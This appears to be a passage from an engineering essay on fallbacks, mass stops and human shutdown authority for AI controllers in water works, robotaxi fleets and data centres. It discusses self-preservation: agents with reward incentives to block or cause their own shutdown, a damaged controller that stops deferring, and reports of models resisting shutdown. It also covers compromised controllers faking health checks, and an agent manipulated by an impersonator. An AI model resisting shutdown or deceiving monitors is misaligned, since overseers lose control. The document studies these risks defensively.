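An attacker who has compromised a controller may also control its health report. Altered software can return the checksum of the original weights, and a model can pass known-answer tests but behave badly at other times. Triton's makers likewise wanted the refinery to look normal while it ran unsafely. In Thapa and colleagues' example of a compromised grid assistant, other tools may reuse the same false information, so their agreement with the assistant doesn't show that it is right.

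The opposite attack is to make a healthy controller look damaged, so that the fallback stops the service. The attacker may not need access to the model, since blocking the heartbeat or blinding a camera could be enough. Each safety mechanism then works as its designers intended. At the water works, a false turbidity alarm that closes the intake while the tank is low could cut off the town's water. An attacker might also force the plant onto its backup controller because the backup's rules are simple and predictable.

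A more sensitive detector makes it harder for an attacker to hide damage but easier to fake it. Suppose the works has two independent alarms and an attacker controls one. If either alarm can close the intake, the attacker can close it at will. If both must agree, the attacker can keep it open by silencing one. With three independent alarms, of which two must agree, an attacker who controls only one can neither close the intake nor keep it open. An attacker who controls two can do both, so the alarms should not share a network, a supplier or a maintenance password.

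Designers can also match the response to the strength of the evidence. A single alarm could call an operator and limit how fast the dose can change, while a second, independent alarm could close the intake. Attackers then gain less from a false alarm, but a real fault that only one detector picks up continues longer. No threshold removes this conflict, so the fallback must be a condition the town can tolerate while someone investigates.

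### What a model can report about itself

An operator can ask a language model whether anything is wrong, but the answer may be unreliable. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) tested eight models whose weights are public, altering their internal activity in some runs but not others and asking each model whether its computation had changed. Over more than 78,000 measurements, none of the models answered better than chance.

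A simple classifier that read the models' internal activity could nevertheless distinguish altered runs from untouched ones, with 75% accuracy in one model and 95.8% in another (guessing would give 50%). An outside monitor could therefore use information that the model's answers leave out.

*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) replaced the word "the" with an unrelated word in the output of 19 models as they wrote. The models reported the substitution in fewer than one reply in a thousand. Most replies became incoherent or fixed on the odd word, and some attributed it to a typing error or the user's question. Yet in all 19 models, predictions for the following words became less certain on average. An operator who asked such a model for an explanation might get a convincing but false one.

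Other experiments are more encouraging. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), some Claude models reported concepts that researchers had inserted into their internal activity, and the production versions gave almost no false alarms. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek et al., 2026) found that a Qwen model normally denied such insertions, but its detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9% when it first read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. False alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. The ability is real, but an alarm that depends on what the model has just read is a poor basis for a safety system.

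How well a model detects damage also depends on the form of the question. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) found that apparent success on yes-or-no questions came entirely from a general shift towards "yes". But when they asked a Llama model which of ten sentences they had altered, it was right up to 88% of the time. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) adds that models often notice an insertion but name the wrong concept. A report like that could justify calling an operator, but not choosing which task to shed.

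In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026), most models reported a disturbance more often as researchers added more noise to their internal activity. But one model also reported a disturbance in 12.6% of undisturbed runs. At that rate, an operator's software that queried the model once a minute would receive about 181 false alarms a day.

### What to judge from outside

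These results support letting a controller's report on its own health add an alarm but never cancel one. Zheng and colleagues similarly want learned components to report "unknown" or "degraded" when their inputs violate the design assumptions, while other software independently checks their outputs. A fairly high false-alarm rate is acceptable for warnings that are easy to act on, such as a request for a laboratory sample.

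A separate monitor should check whether the controller is still running on time and whether its weights match the approved copy. It also has to compare the controller's commands with measurements that the controller cannot alter. The controller shouldn't decide when to regain control after suspected damage, since it could declare itself repaired while still damaged. The monitor can fail too, but it can be much simpler than the model, and technicians can test it with deliberate faults.

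Better evidence could justify giving self-report more weight. Ferrara's method is a good start because it includes runs with no change and random disturbances of similar strength, and it compares the model's report with what an outsider could infer from the output alone. Tests for a plant would have to use the kinds of damage that matter there, such as altered weights, faulty processors and frozen sensors, including kinds absent from the model's training. An independent team should also try to suppress the warnings and to provoke false ones.

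The trials would also have to be long. Ferrara trained one model to report his alterations, and it classified 100 altered and 100 untouched runs without a mistake. But 100 untouched runs without a false alarm are compatible with a false-alarm rate of about 3%, which would mean 43 false alarms a day at one check a minute. Showing with 95% confidence that false alarms come less than once a year would take about three years without one at a single plant, or a month without one at each of 36 similar plants.

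## What happens when many controllers stop at once

Having 36 similar plants makes a detector quicker to test, but the plants can also react together. If they all run the same software, one faulty update could close all 36 intakes within a minute. When a single town's intake closes, the town can use the water in its tank and perhaps borrow more from its neighbours, but it can't borrow if their intakes have closed too.

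People who run single machines tend to disagree with people who run whole networks about when a machine should stop. The owner of a car, train or data centre wants it to withdraw at the first sign of trouble, because staying on puts it at risk, while a grid operator or traffic authority wants it to stay on through brief disturbances, because its withdrawal affects everyone else. Whether stopping is safe depends on the unit's surroundings, including any other units that have just stopped.

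The failure rate of a single unit does not show how often many units will stop together. Suppose 1,000 robotaxis each stop at random once in 1,000 hours, for half an hour. On average, half a car is stopped at any moment, and the chance of finding 100 stopped together is practically zero. Now suppose they also share a cloud service that fails once in five years and stops them all. Each car's rate of stopping rises by only about 2%, but all 1,000 cars now stop at once about every five years.

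### The Wuhan outage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service of the internet company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads across the Chinese city of Wuhan. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer cited in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) said at least 100 cars were affected. *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026) reports that some cars stood on overpasses and elevated roads, and that passengers spent up to two hours inside. The doors opened, but some passengers did not want to step out into heavy traffic.

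Police reported no injuries. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese news site ifeng, says several drivers ran into the back of stopped cars.

Help was uneven, much as it was in San Francisco. One passenger saw a message on his screen that staff would arrive in five minutes. After ten minutes, he pressed the emergency button and reached an agent in about 15 seconds, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026). Another passenger pressed the button several times, was cut off each time, and then called the helpline more than 20 times before anyone answered, according to a later ifeng news report.

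The only official explanation so far is "system failure". A city transport official said in early April that the findings would be made public, but FintecDaily reported in September that Baidu had still not disclosed the cause. According to the ifeng commentary, the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a minimal risk strategy that stopped each car where it was. This fits the agent's statement to the first passenger that there was a network fault. However, the account is unofficial and does not explain what went wrong in the cloud.

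If that explanation is right, the cars' own cameras and brakes may have been working. Stopping may be tolerable for one car with a broken radio, but it was a bad response for 100 cars on the ring roads.

Three Chinese agencies met officials from cities with robotaxis in April, told local governments to review their own services and stopped issuing new licences for level 4 vehicles, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). Baidu's Wuhan service was suspended as well. The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026) reports that the review ended in late June and some cities began to issue permits again. By August, people could hail robotaxis in three outer districts of Wuhan.

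The longer-lasting change may be a mandatory national standard for level 3 and level 4 driving systems, which takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026). A draft completed in June required a car's onboard software to handle an unstable connection or the failure of remote assistance, according to the ifeng commentary. TechNode reports that the final text also covers remote assistance. A rule like the draft's addresses the suspected cause directly, since a car that can reach a side street alone need not block a bridge. But a test of one car with its connection cut would not show that 100 cars looking for a place to stop will soon fill the nearest side streets.

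### Data centres that left the grid together

The best measurements of a mass stop come from Virginia, where grid operators continuously record load and voltage. The equipment that stopped was ordinary automatic protection, not AI, although some of the computers behind it may well have been running AI. The findings about simultaneous stops apply regardless of how each device reaches its decision.

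A short circuit on a power line lowers the voltage over a wide area until breakers disconnect the line. Computers tolerate low voltage badly, so data centres have batteries or flywheels that take over immediately, and diesel generators for longer interruptions. Switching to backup costs the owner very little and can prevent a crash that could cost a great deal.

On 10 July 2024, a failed lightning arrester caused a permanent fault on a 230 kV line. The breakers opened and then tried to reconnect the line, as they normally do, because many faults clear by themselves. Three attempts at each end of the line produced six voltage dips in 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds. About 1,500 MW of data-centre load left the grid. NERC, which writes reliability standards for the North American grid, found in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* that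 the customers' own equipment had disconnected all of it.

Most of the lasting loss came from a device that counts disturbances. When it counts a set number within a set time, typically three in one minute, it moves the whole site to backup power until someone reconnects it by hand. This is presumably meant to avoid draining the batteries when the supply keeps failing. In 2024 the second dip came half a second after the first, and the third about 15 seconds later. Roughly 1,260 MW disconnected at the third dip and stayed off for hours. Counting the first two dips as one event would have delayed the disconnection by only five seconds, until the fourth dip.

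Both schemes worked as configured. The utility had set its breakers to restore a line, and the data centres had set their counters to protect against an unreliable supply, but nobody had compared the settings.

A similar event in February 2025 also removed about 1,500 MW, according to PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and neighbouring areas. The largest so far happened on 22 July 2026, after a conductor pulled loose from its fitting. The times below come from preliminary findings by Dominion, the local utility, published with Wharton (2026) in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*.

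| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 07:56:09 | Breakers disconnect the faulty line, reconnect it and disconnect it again |
| 07:56:25–07:56:30 | Each end tries again and fails |
| 07:56:33 | Data centres drawing 2,970 MW switch to backup power |
| 07:57:25–07:57:30 | The last attempts fail, and the line stays off |
| 07:57:40 | Another 1,099 MW switches to backup power |
| 07:57:40–07:58:14 | Three capacitor banks, which raise voltage, disconnect |
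| 07:59:05–07:59:55 | Two reactors, which lower voltage, connect |

The first drop left the lines lightly loaded, so the voltage rose, as it did in the Iberian blackout. PJM attributes the second drop to this high voltage. The second drop also came within 15 seconds of the last two attempts to reconnect the line, so further voltage dips may have contributed. The two drops add up to 4,069 MW, but load across PJM's whole area fell by 3,779 MW, perhaps because some sites from the first drop were already returning. The operators use a round figure of 3,800 MW.

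The grid coped. Its frequency, normally 60 Hz, peaked at 60.092 Hz, and PJM cut generation to bring the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes. The data centres returned within half an hour, faster than in 2024. The preliminary findings do not mention counting devices, and Wharton says only that the transfer was probably due to how the sites respond to voltage disturbances.

Still, Dominion's area lost about 22% of its load in a minute or so. A larger loss is possible, because the two main clusters of data centres there can draw up to about 4,250 and 2,190 MW, though not necessarily at the same time.

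### Trains that waited for a technician

In Virginia, the equipment was near people who could reset it, but during the British power cut of 9 August 2019, much of the equipment that needed resetting was on trains between stations.

National Grid ESO, which then operated the British grid, described the power cut in its technical report of September 2019. Just before 5 p.m., lightning struck a transmission line, and an offshore wind farm, a gas power station and many small generators lost output within moments. The frequency fell to 48.8 Hz, and automatic load shedding cut off about 1.1 million customers. Around 60 trains of one family, on routes through London, shut themselves down because the frequency had fallen below 49 Hz.

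The frequency was back to normal in about five minutes, but many trains stayed shut down. Drivers could restart the ones with an older version of the software. On trains with a newer version, the shutdown had locked, and a technician had to come with a laptop to restart them. Each stranded train also blocked the trains behind it, including ones with nothing wrong, and the disruption lasted for hours.

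I think this case is the most useful of the three to designers, because the original stop did much less harm than the reset. If every driver had been able to clear the lock, a five-minute disturbance need not have caused hours of delay.

### How one disturbance becomes a mass stop

The three cases follow the same sequence, although the evidence for Wuhan is weaker:

| Step | Wuhan | Virginia | Britain |
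|---|---|---|---|
| Many units share a trigger | Probably a lost cloud connection | Voltage dips from one line | Frequency below 49 Hz |
| They respond together | Cars stop in their lanes | Sites switch to backup power | Trains shut down |
| Conditions worsen for the rest | Blocked roads and a busy helpline | High voltage, so more sites leave | Blocked tracks |
| Recovery needs people | Staff and police go to the cars | Sites reconnect by hand, in 2024 | Technicians go to the trains |

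The third step determines whether a mass stop grows. If each wave of stops causes another that is r times as large, the total is the first wave multiplied by 1/(1 − r), if r is below 1. In Virginia the second wave was 0.37 times the first. At that ratio, later waves would have brought the total to about 4,700 MW. No third wave came. Dominion credits the capacitor banks that disconnected and the operators' actions with bringing the voltage down. If r were 1 or more, the waves would not shrink and would end only when no sensitive units were left or someone intervened.

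Similar settings raise r, because units with the same voltage tolerance all stop at the same voltage. POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, a commentary by Shalin Savalia, who designs data-centre power systems at Amazon Web Services, blames the industry's habit of copying reference designs from one campus to the next. A fleet of AI controllers may share far more than settings, including its weights, updates, cloud service and the detector that triggers a stop, so the cause could just as well come from inside the units. An attacker who can get one false signal to all the units doesn't have to break into each one.

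### Ways to keep stops from coinciding

The main remedy is a ride-through requirement, a rule that a unit must keep operating through disturbances of a stated depth and length, or resume promptly. A data centre might have to run its computers on batteries through a short dip and then return to the grid. A robotaxi could have to drive without the cloud for long enough to leave the main road. The limits have to match real disturbances. When planners in Texas are unsure of a site's settings, they assume that it will disconnect if voltage falls below 75% of normal for 20 milliseconds, POWER Magazine reports. The 2024 dips fell to between 25% and 40% of normal and lasted at least 42 milliseconds, so a site with those settings would have disconnected at the first one.

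Units that must disconnect can do so at different times. Suppose 100 sites draw 38 MW each, and each waits a random time of up to ten minutes before starting a long switch to its generators, using its batteries only during the dips. In July 2026, the attempts to reconnect the line ended after 81 seconds. By then, about 14% of these sites would have disconnected, removing about 500 MW of demand, and the rest would have stayed connected because their supply had returned to normal. This works only if the batteries can cover repeated dips, and it does not help a machine that has to stop within a second.

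A third approach is to limit how many units one fault can stop. An operator could split 1,000 cars into ten groups with separate cloud servers and update one group at a time, so that a bad update or a failed server would stop only about 100 cars. The operator could also require units to get clearance from a coordinator before stopping as a precaution, but this is less attractive because the coordinator becomes another shared part that can fail or be attacked. No such limit should prevent a unit from stopping when it detects immediate danger, such as a person under the car.

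Operators need a separate plan for recovery. The trains would have recovered much sooner if the driver or a control centre could have reset them. But an easy remote reset would weaken the latch, so operators should allow one only after an outside disturbance, the same condition that applies to returning from a backup controller. A unit that may itself be damaged should stay stopped until someone can inspect it on site. The reset also needs a connection that is unaffected by whatever caused the stop, since in Wuhan a reset sent through the cloud might never have arrived.

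Units should not all come back at once either. NERC warns that large loads can disturb the grid when they return, and recommends that agreements with their owners set how fast they may reconnect. It also advises utilities to consider sensitive loads when setting how long a line waits before it reconnects automatically. In the 2024 case, a wait of more than a minute after the second dip would have kept the third from completing the count, though the line would have been out of service a little longer.

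### The risk of riding through

All this would require each owner to accept more risk for the benefit of others. Savalia favours ride-through but admits that it lets disturbances reach further into a building than current designs allow. Some sites would need only new settings, some would need changes to suppliers' firmware, and others a redesign that takes years. Some existing equipment cannot ride through disturbances at all.

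The problem is worse for an AI controller, because continuing to operate through a disturbance may leave a damaged model in charge. The safer choice can also depend on how many controllers stop at once. In an invented example, a car that has lost its cloud connection has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing an injury while it drives to a side street. If it stops in its lane and no other cars stop nearby, the chance is 1 in 500,000. Each further car that stops nearby adds another 1 in 500,000 to every stopped car's risk, because queues grow and ambulances are delayed.

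| Cars stopping together | Risk per car if they stop | Risk per car if they drive on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 | 20 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

Stopping is five times safer if one car does it, but 20 times more dangerous for each car if 100 stop at once. If the fault has corrupted the software that recognises pedestrians, however, the risk of driving on might be 1 in 1,000. All 100 cars should then stop, even though they would block the road.

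Ride-through, which means keeping a controller running through a disturbance, suits external problems that leave the controller intact, such as a voltage dip or a lost connection. It is the wrong response to evidence that the controller is damaged. The hardest case is damage that every unit shares, for instance from a corrupted update, because continuing and stopping are then both dangerous. A backup controller of a different design helps most in this case.

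### Where the rules stand

Grid authorities faced a similar problem with wind and solar plants, whose equipment used to disconnect during minor disturbances. PJM approved voluntary ride-through guidelines for these plants in 2019, and Savalia notes that they later came under mandatory standards. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's Operating Committee, said after the July 2026 event that the data centres were "disconnecting too early".

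Texas has moved fastest. According to NERC (2026), ERCOT proposed ride-through requirements in November 2025 for large sites where computing and similar electronics make up at least half of demand. The state regulator approved requirements on 9 July 2026, and they took effect on 1 August.

On 16 July 2026, six days before the largest Virginia event, the federal energy regulator, FERC, ordered NERC to write mandatory standards for data centres and other computing loads. FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) requires the first standards by 31 December 2026 and a plan for the next phase by 1 March 2027. The first phase will cover connection requirements and the data planners need to model these sites, but not minimum ride-through requirements. PJM expects ride-through rules from NERC in 2027, and NERC (2026) lists them as a high priority.

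Walton (2026) reports in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* that the first standards passed their final industry ballot in October. They would apply to computing loads of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kV or more, and still needed approval from NERC's board and federal regulators. Patel (2026) reports in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* that NERC and PJM each submitted proposals to FERC in November. PJM (2026) filed its proposal on 16 November without waiting for the second phase, aiming to keep data centres connected during disturbances on the transmission grid.

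These American rules cover sites that draw power for computing. They would not apply to a robotaxi fleet, or to dozens of water treatment plants that run the same dosing model and close their intakes in response to the same alarm.

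## Does protecting capacity weaken human authority?

Ride-through rules and spare controllers both keep a system running when something would otherwise stop it. A controller that keeps running through faults might also keep running when people want it to stop, which would weaken human control. Whether it does depends on what its designers chose to protect.

### Service, machine and control

"Keeping capacity" can mean that the town still gets safe water, that a particular machine keeps running, or that the AI keeps choosing the dose. At the water works, these come apart in quite ordinary events:

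| Event | Safe water continues | The AI's main computer runs | The AI is in charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| An operator switches to the backup controller, and the AI only records data | Yes | Yes | No |
| The main computer burns out, and the backup controller takes over | Yes | No | No |
| The main computer burns out, and a spare runs the same model | Yes | No | Yes |
| The AI underdoses all night on a frozen reading | No | Yes | Yes |

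Fail-operational engineering protects a service regardless of which component provides it. The steering system described by Stolte and colleagues keeps working because its faulty motor drops out, and the LADEE team was prepared to risk the spacecraft to complete its burn.

Protecting capacity doesn't require the AI to stay in charge. A Simplex backup keeps the plant running by taking control from the AI, although the plant may then be fail-degraded if the backup wastes chemicals. An owner can therefore require an uninterrupted water supply and still let an operator disconnect the AI at any time.

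Protecting capacity conflicts with human authority only when nothing except the AI can do the job, because disconnecting the AI then stops the service too. Some tasks, such as driving in heavy traffic, are like this from the start. In other cases, the owner gradually creates the dependence by throwing out the old reference table that staff could use in place of the AI, or by letting them forget how to use it.

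### Why a goal can be a reason to stay on

A different worry is that the AI itself might work to stay in charge. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when people try to correct it. Such a system tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off, and does not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least reports them. It preserves people's ability to shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems.

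A system that pursues a goal can have a reason to resist being switched off. Suppose a program chooses whatever actions it expects to maximise the hours in which the town has water. If it calculates that the town will have water for fewer hours after a shutdown, then preventing the shutdown scores higher than allowing it. The program needs no survival instinct for this, and the same reasoning applies to almost any goal.

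An obvious remedy is to reward the program for shutting down on request, but the reward is hard to set. Suppose normal running is worth 10, an operator will press the button with probability one half, and interfering with the button costs 1. The program's expected scores are then:

| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Prevent the press | Cause the press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 9 | 3 |
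| 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 16 | 13 | 9 | 15 |

If the reward for being shut down is too low, the program does best by blocking the shutdown button, and if it is too high, by getting someone to press it. Only a reward close to the value of running normally removes both incentives. A technique called utility indifference keeps the two values equal as circumstances change by giving the program, on shutdown, the reward it would have expected if it had kept running.

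Soares and colleagues found that this fails too. In one of their examples, an agent writes the software for heavy machinery on a building site. The agent loses nothing from shutdown, so it has no reason to work on making the machinery obey the stop button.

Their other example uses a coin toss, which a storm can replace. Suppose a dry night is worth 10 to the program, a stormy one is worth 0, and the two are equally likely, so leaving its button alone is worth 5 on average. If the program instead arranges for the button to be pressed whenever a storm arrives, it runs normally only on dry nights, which are worth 10, and its compensation for being stopped also rises to 10. The program therefore does best by having itself switched off during storms, which is when the town needs it.

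Researchers have since proposed other remedies, including goals with a time limit and agents that have no preference about how long they run; *ShutdownMod* (2026) lists nine papers proposing such remedies. These remedies have drawbacks. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes agents trained to be neutral about the length of a simple game. They choose a short run about as often as a long one, even when they could collect far more in the long one. That is awkward in a controller meant to run for years.

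This problem is unlikely to arise with most of the controllers described so far. Soares and colleagues say that simple agents are straightforward to switch off, and that the problem appears only when an agent can consider options such as disabling its shutdown code. A dosing model that turns four river readings into a number can't consider such options, but an agent that plans ahead, writes software and manages other machines might. Thorstad adds that the argument needs more premises than its proponents usually give, since an agent may have several goals, and a concern for people's wishes could outweigh the usefulness of staying on. Experiments have found that some current AI models resist shutdown in some situations, though Thorstad considers this evidence limited.

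### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when an agent would choose to leave its off switch working. They found that it is more likely to do so if it is unsure what people want.

In their game, a robot is considering an action whose value to a person, U, it does not know for certain. It has three options:

- act at once, which yields U;
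- switch itself off, which yields 0;
- defer, which means announcing the action and letting the person either allow it or switch the robot off.

If the person always judges correctly, deferring yields U when U is positive and 0 when U is negative. That is never worse than the other two options, so the robot has no reason to disable the switch.

People make mistakes, however. Suppose the AI controller at the water works proposes to treat storm water with an unusual dose. The action is worth +10 if the dose is right, which has a probability of 0.6, and −20 if it is wrong. The operator errs one time in five, either by blocking a good dose or by allowing a bad one. The expected values are:

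- acting: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2;
- switching off: 0;
- deferring: 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 20 = 3.2.

The controller defers, even to a fallible operator. Suppose that damage, perhaps a few corrupted weights, leads it to put the probability of success at 0.99. It then calculates the expected value of acting as 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 20 = 9.7 and of deferring as 0.99 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.01 × 0.2 × 20 = 7.9, so it stops deferring. The true probability is still 0.6, so the expected value to the town is −2 if the controller acts and 3.2 if it defers.

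With the same stakes, the range in which the controller defers depends on how often the operator errs:

| Operator's error rate | The controller defers if it puts success between |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 100% |
| 1% | 2% and 99.5% |
| 5% | 10% and 97% |
| 20% | 33% and 89% |
| 50% | Never |

A more reliable operator widens the range of success estimates at which the controller does better by deferring, but a controller that is certain of success never does better by deferring to someone who can err. Damage to the controller's estimate of the operator's reliability can also stop it from deferring. Suppose the controller estimates a 0.8 chance of success. If it thinks the operator errs one time in five, it values acting alone at 4 and deferring at 5.6, so it defers. If it comes to think the operator errs half the time, the value of deferring falls to 2 and it acts alone.

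Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this consequence and defend it in some cases. They write that a car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch. They also warn designers that an agent will be hard to correct if it is overconfident and ineffective if it is underconfident. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise finds that a very uncertain robot asks so often that it is of little use.

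The result may also fail if the agent can get the same information elsewhere, because it could then do better by disabling the switch, learning what it needs and then deciding. *The Veto Variable* (2026) also stresses this condition. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that the game assumes an agent already trying to serve the person, which is an unsolved design problem. A year before the game appeared, Soares and colleagues raised the related difficulty that an agent unsure of what people want can still resist correction if its designers made a mistake in how it learns what they want.

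A controller's deference depends on its estimates, which damage can change. The power to disconnect it must therefore not depend on anything it calculates. At the water works, a hand switch on the PLC could make the PLC ignore the AI's set-points and follow the backup's. It helps if the controller also defers of its own accord, since it will request help earlier, but the switch has to work even when the controller does not defer.

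*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) reaches the same conclusion from a legal perspective and notes that a language model's output does nothing until an ordinary program carries it out. People can stop that program by ordinary means, such as revoking its password or cutting its connection.

### Keeping shutdown possible

A switch is useful only if the plant can survive its use. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, turned this into explicit requirements. They used a method called STPA, which engineers developed for accidents that arise from the interaction of working parts. The analyst lists the states of a system that could lead to a loss, then turns each one into a constraint that the design must satisfy. One of their eight hazards is a deployment with dependencies that prevent safe rollback (a return to the earlier arrangement)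 or shutdown. It leads to three constraints:

| Constraint | What it could mean at the water works |
|---|---|
| The deployment must never create dependencies that prevent rollback or emergency shutdown | The PLC keeps the old dosing rules, and the tank always holds a reserve |
| If such a dependency appears, the system must detect it and restore the ability to shut down before the AI takes further safety-relevant actions | A failed test of the backup suspends the AI's control of the dose |
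| If losses have followed, people must isolate the AI by other means, repair the harm and redesign the deployment before using it again | Staff unplug the AI's network link and treat the water by hand |

The constraint on dependencies is strict because it applies at every point during operation. Suppose the AI lets the tank run down each evening so that it can refill it with cheap electricity at night. A full tank lasts four hours, and the on-call operator in the earlier example needed 95 minutes to set a new dose. If the tank were less than about 40% full, the operators could no longer close the intake and restore treatment before the town ran out of water. The AI would have taken away their ability to stop the plant by saving money, without resisting anyone. A fixed minimum tank level in the PLC would prevent this.

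The constraint on restoring shutdown is harder to apply to a water works. Carlucci and colleagues studied coding agents inside an imaginary AI company based on public documents. A company can pause a coding agent with little disruption. If the backup at the water works fails its test and the AI then has to stop, nothing is left to set the dose. A workable version of the constraint would hold the AI to a narrow range of doses and bring an operator on site until the backup is repaired.

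Their analysis also lists ways a stop command can fail. The command may depend on the program's cooperation, it may reach the wrong copy, or processes the program started may keep running after it stops. A stop can also interrupt a task. At the water works, that could leave a filter's wash valve open and drain treated water from the tank. A test of the switch should therefore check both whether the AI has stopped and what the valves do afterwards.

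Carlucci and colleagues found that published safety frameworks name someone who can authorise the temporary deployment of a model before its audit is complete, but nobody who can pause or restrict its use. A water company could easily make the same omission by recording who may give the AI a new task but not who may take one away.

### When disconnection is the danger

The opposing argument is that an easy off switch is itself a hazard. Carlucci and colleagues partly support this by listing stopping a normally operating system as an unsafe action. Soares and colleagues ask whether an agent in charge of heavy machinery should halt it all immediately, since that could endanger people nearby. According to *Corrigibility Transformation*, Carey and Everitt (2023) formally required that shutdown cause no harm.

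Perez recounts a railway accident in Quebec in July 2013 that shows how a routine shutdown can kill. A freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil was parked overnight on a slope above the town of Lac-Mégantic. The driver had set too few hand brakes to hold it, so it also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to maintain their pressure. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut off its fuel and switched off its electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed. With the engine off, the air leaked away and the train rolled into the town, where the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

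People also press stop buttons without good reason. One British train company recorded 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay. Software can be worse at judging who is giving the order. Perez cites an AI agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. An attacker could cut off a town's water without corrupting the AI if it obeyed a stop command from anyone.

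A decision made outside the plant can also stop its controller. On 12 June 2026 the American government barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and full access did not return until 1 July. A plant whose controller depended on either model could have lost that controller for up to 19 days.

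Lawmakers have given this side of the problem little attention. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button, or something similar, that halts them in a safe state. Perez points out that the Act does not define a safe state or specify who may order the halt. A California bill, S.B. 1047, would have made developers consider whether shutting down a model could disrupt critical infrastructure, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

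### Making disconnection safe to use

These cases are a good reason to control who can stop an essential service. They are a much weaker reason to keep the AI in charge, because most plants can use separate switches for stopping the service and removing the AI from control. The water works could have one switch that moves control from the AI to the backup and another that closes the intake. The intake switch should have stricter rules, because using it by mistake can leave a town without water, while switching to the backup by mistake wastes some chemicals.

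Protecting the service with a backup strengthens human authority because operators can disconnect the AI more readily. The backup has to be ready before they do. Suppose that leaving a damaged controller in charge overnight would do 100 units of harm. Disconnecting it would do 50 if the town loses its water, but only 1 if a backup takes over. An operator who wants to minimise the expected harm should disconnect the controller when the probability that it is damaged exceeds 50% without a backup, or 1% with one. A slight suspicion is therefore enough to act on when there is a backup, whereas an operator without one has to wait until damage is more likely than not, and by then it may be too late.

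Authentication helps guard against strangers and attackers. The PLC could accept a remote command to close the intake only from a named operator, and could require a second person to confirm it when the tank is low. Thapa and colleagues recommend similar limits on the AI, with narrow permissions, human approval for some actions and a way to roll them back. But every check can also delay a stop that people need, and a check that relies on the network fails when the network does. The site should therefore also have a physical switch from the AI to the backup that any trained member of staff can use without a password. The shutdown relay on the intake needs no permission either, because it responds to dirt it has already measured.

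California's refinery rules are a model for dividing this authority. Any employee may recommend a shutdown because of a safety hazard, and the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one. People who ask for a stop also need to know that someone has heard them. On most current British trains, a passenger alarm pulled between stations alerts the driver without applying the brakes, which avoids stranding people in a tunnel. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, passengers in a smoke-filled train pulled the alarm and saw no response. About 13 of them, including children, climbed out onto the track.

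Thorstad argues that resisting shutdown may be desirable in some circumstances. An interlock (a simple rule that blocks a dangerous command) can also handle those cases. If closing the intake would cut off a hospital, a rule in the PLC that engineers can test should block the command, and a named person should be able to override the rule. The AI itself should not be able to refuse the command, because a damaged AI could then refuse it too.

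Reconnecting the AI should be harder than disconnecting it. The American aviation regulator followed this principle when it grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019. It acted within days of the aircraft's second crash, before anyone had established the cause, and set no date for the aircraft's return. It lifted the ban in November 2020, after specifying the corrections that each aircraft needed before it could fly again. A water company could let one operator disconnect the AI on suspicion alone, but require an engineer who was not on that shift to confirm the repair before the AI regains control.

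## Choosing and ordering the responses for one plant

Most plants can use more than one of the five responses. A designer can assign a response to each kind of damage and decide in advance which one follows if the first is not enough. For example, a water treatment plant might restrict its AI after a minor fault, replace it after a serious one, and stop treatment only when nobody can tell whether the water is safe.

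### Two tests for a fallback

A fallback has to take effect before harm occurs. In symbols,

detection time + switching time + response time < time to harm.

Detection time starts when the fault occurs, not when the alarm sounds. Switching time is how long it takes to move control from the AI to its replacement, which for a person includes the drive to the plant. Response time is how long the equipment takes to act on a command, such as the time a valve takes to close. The designer should add up the longest plausible times and compare the total with the shortest plausible time to harm. A response could pass this test with average times and still come too late when a step takes longer than average.

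The plant also has to be able to stay in its new condition:

holding time > time to repair.

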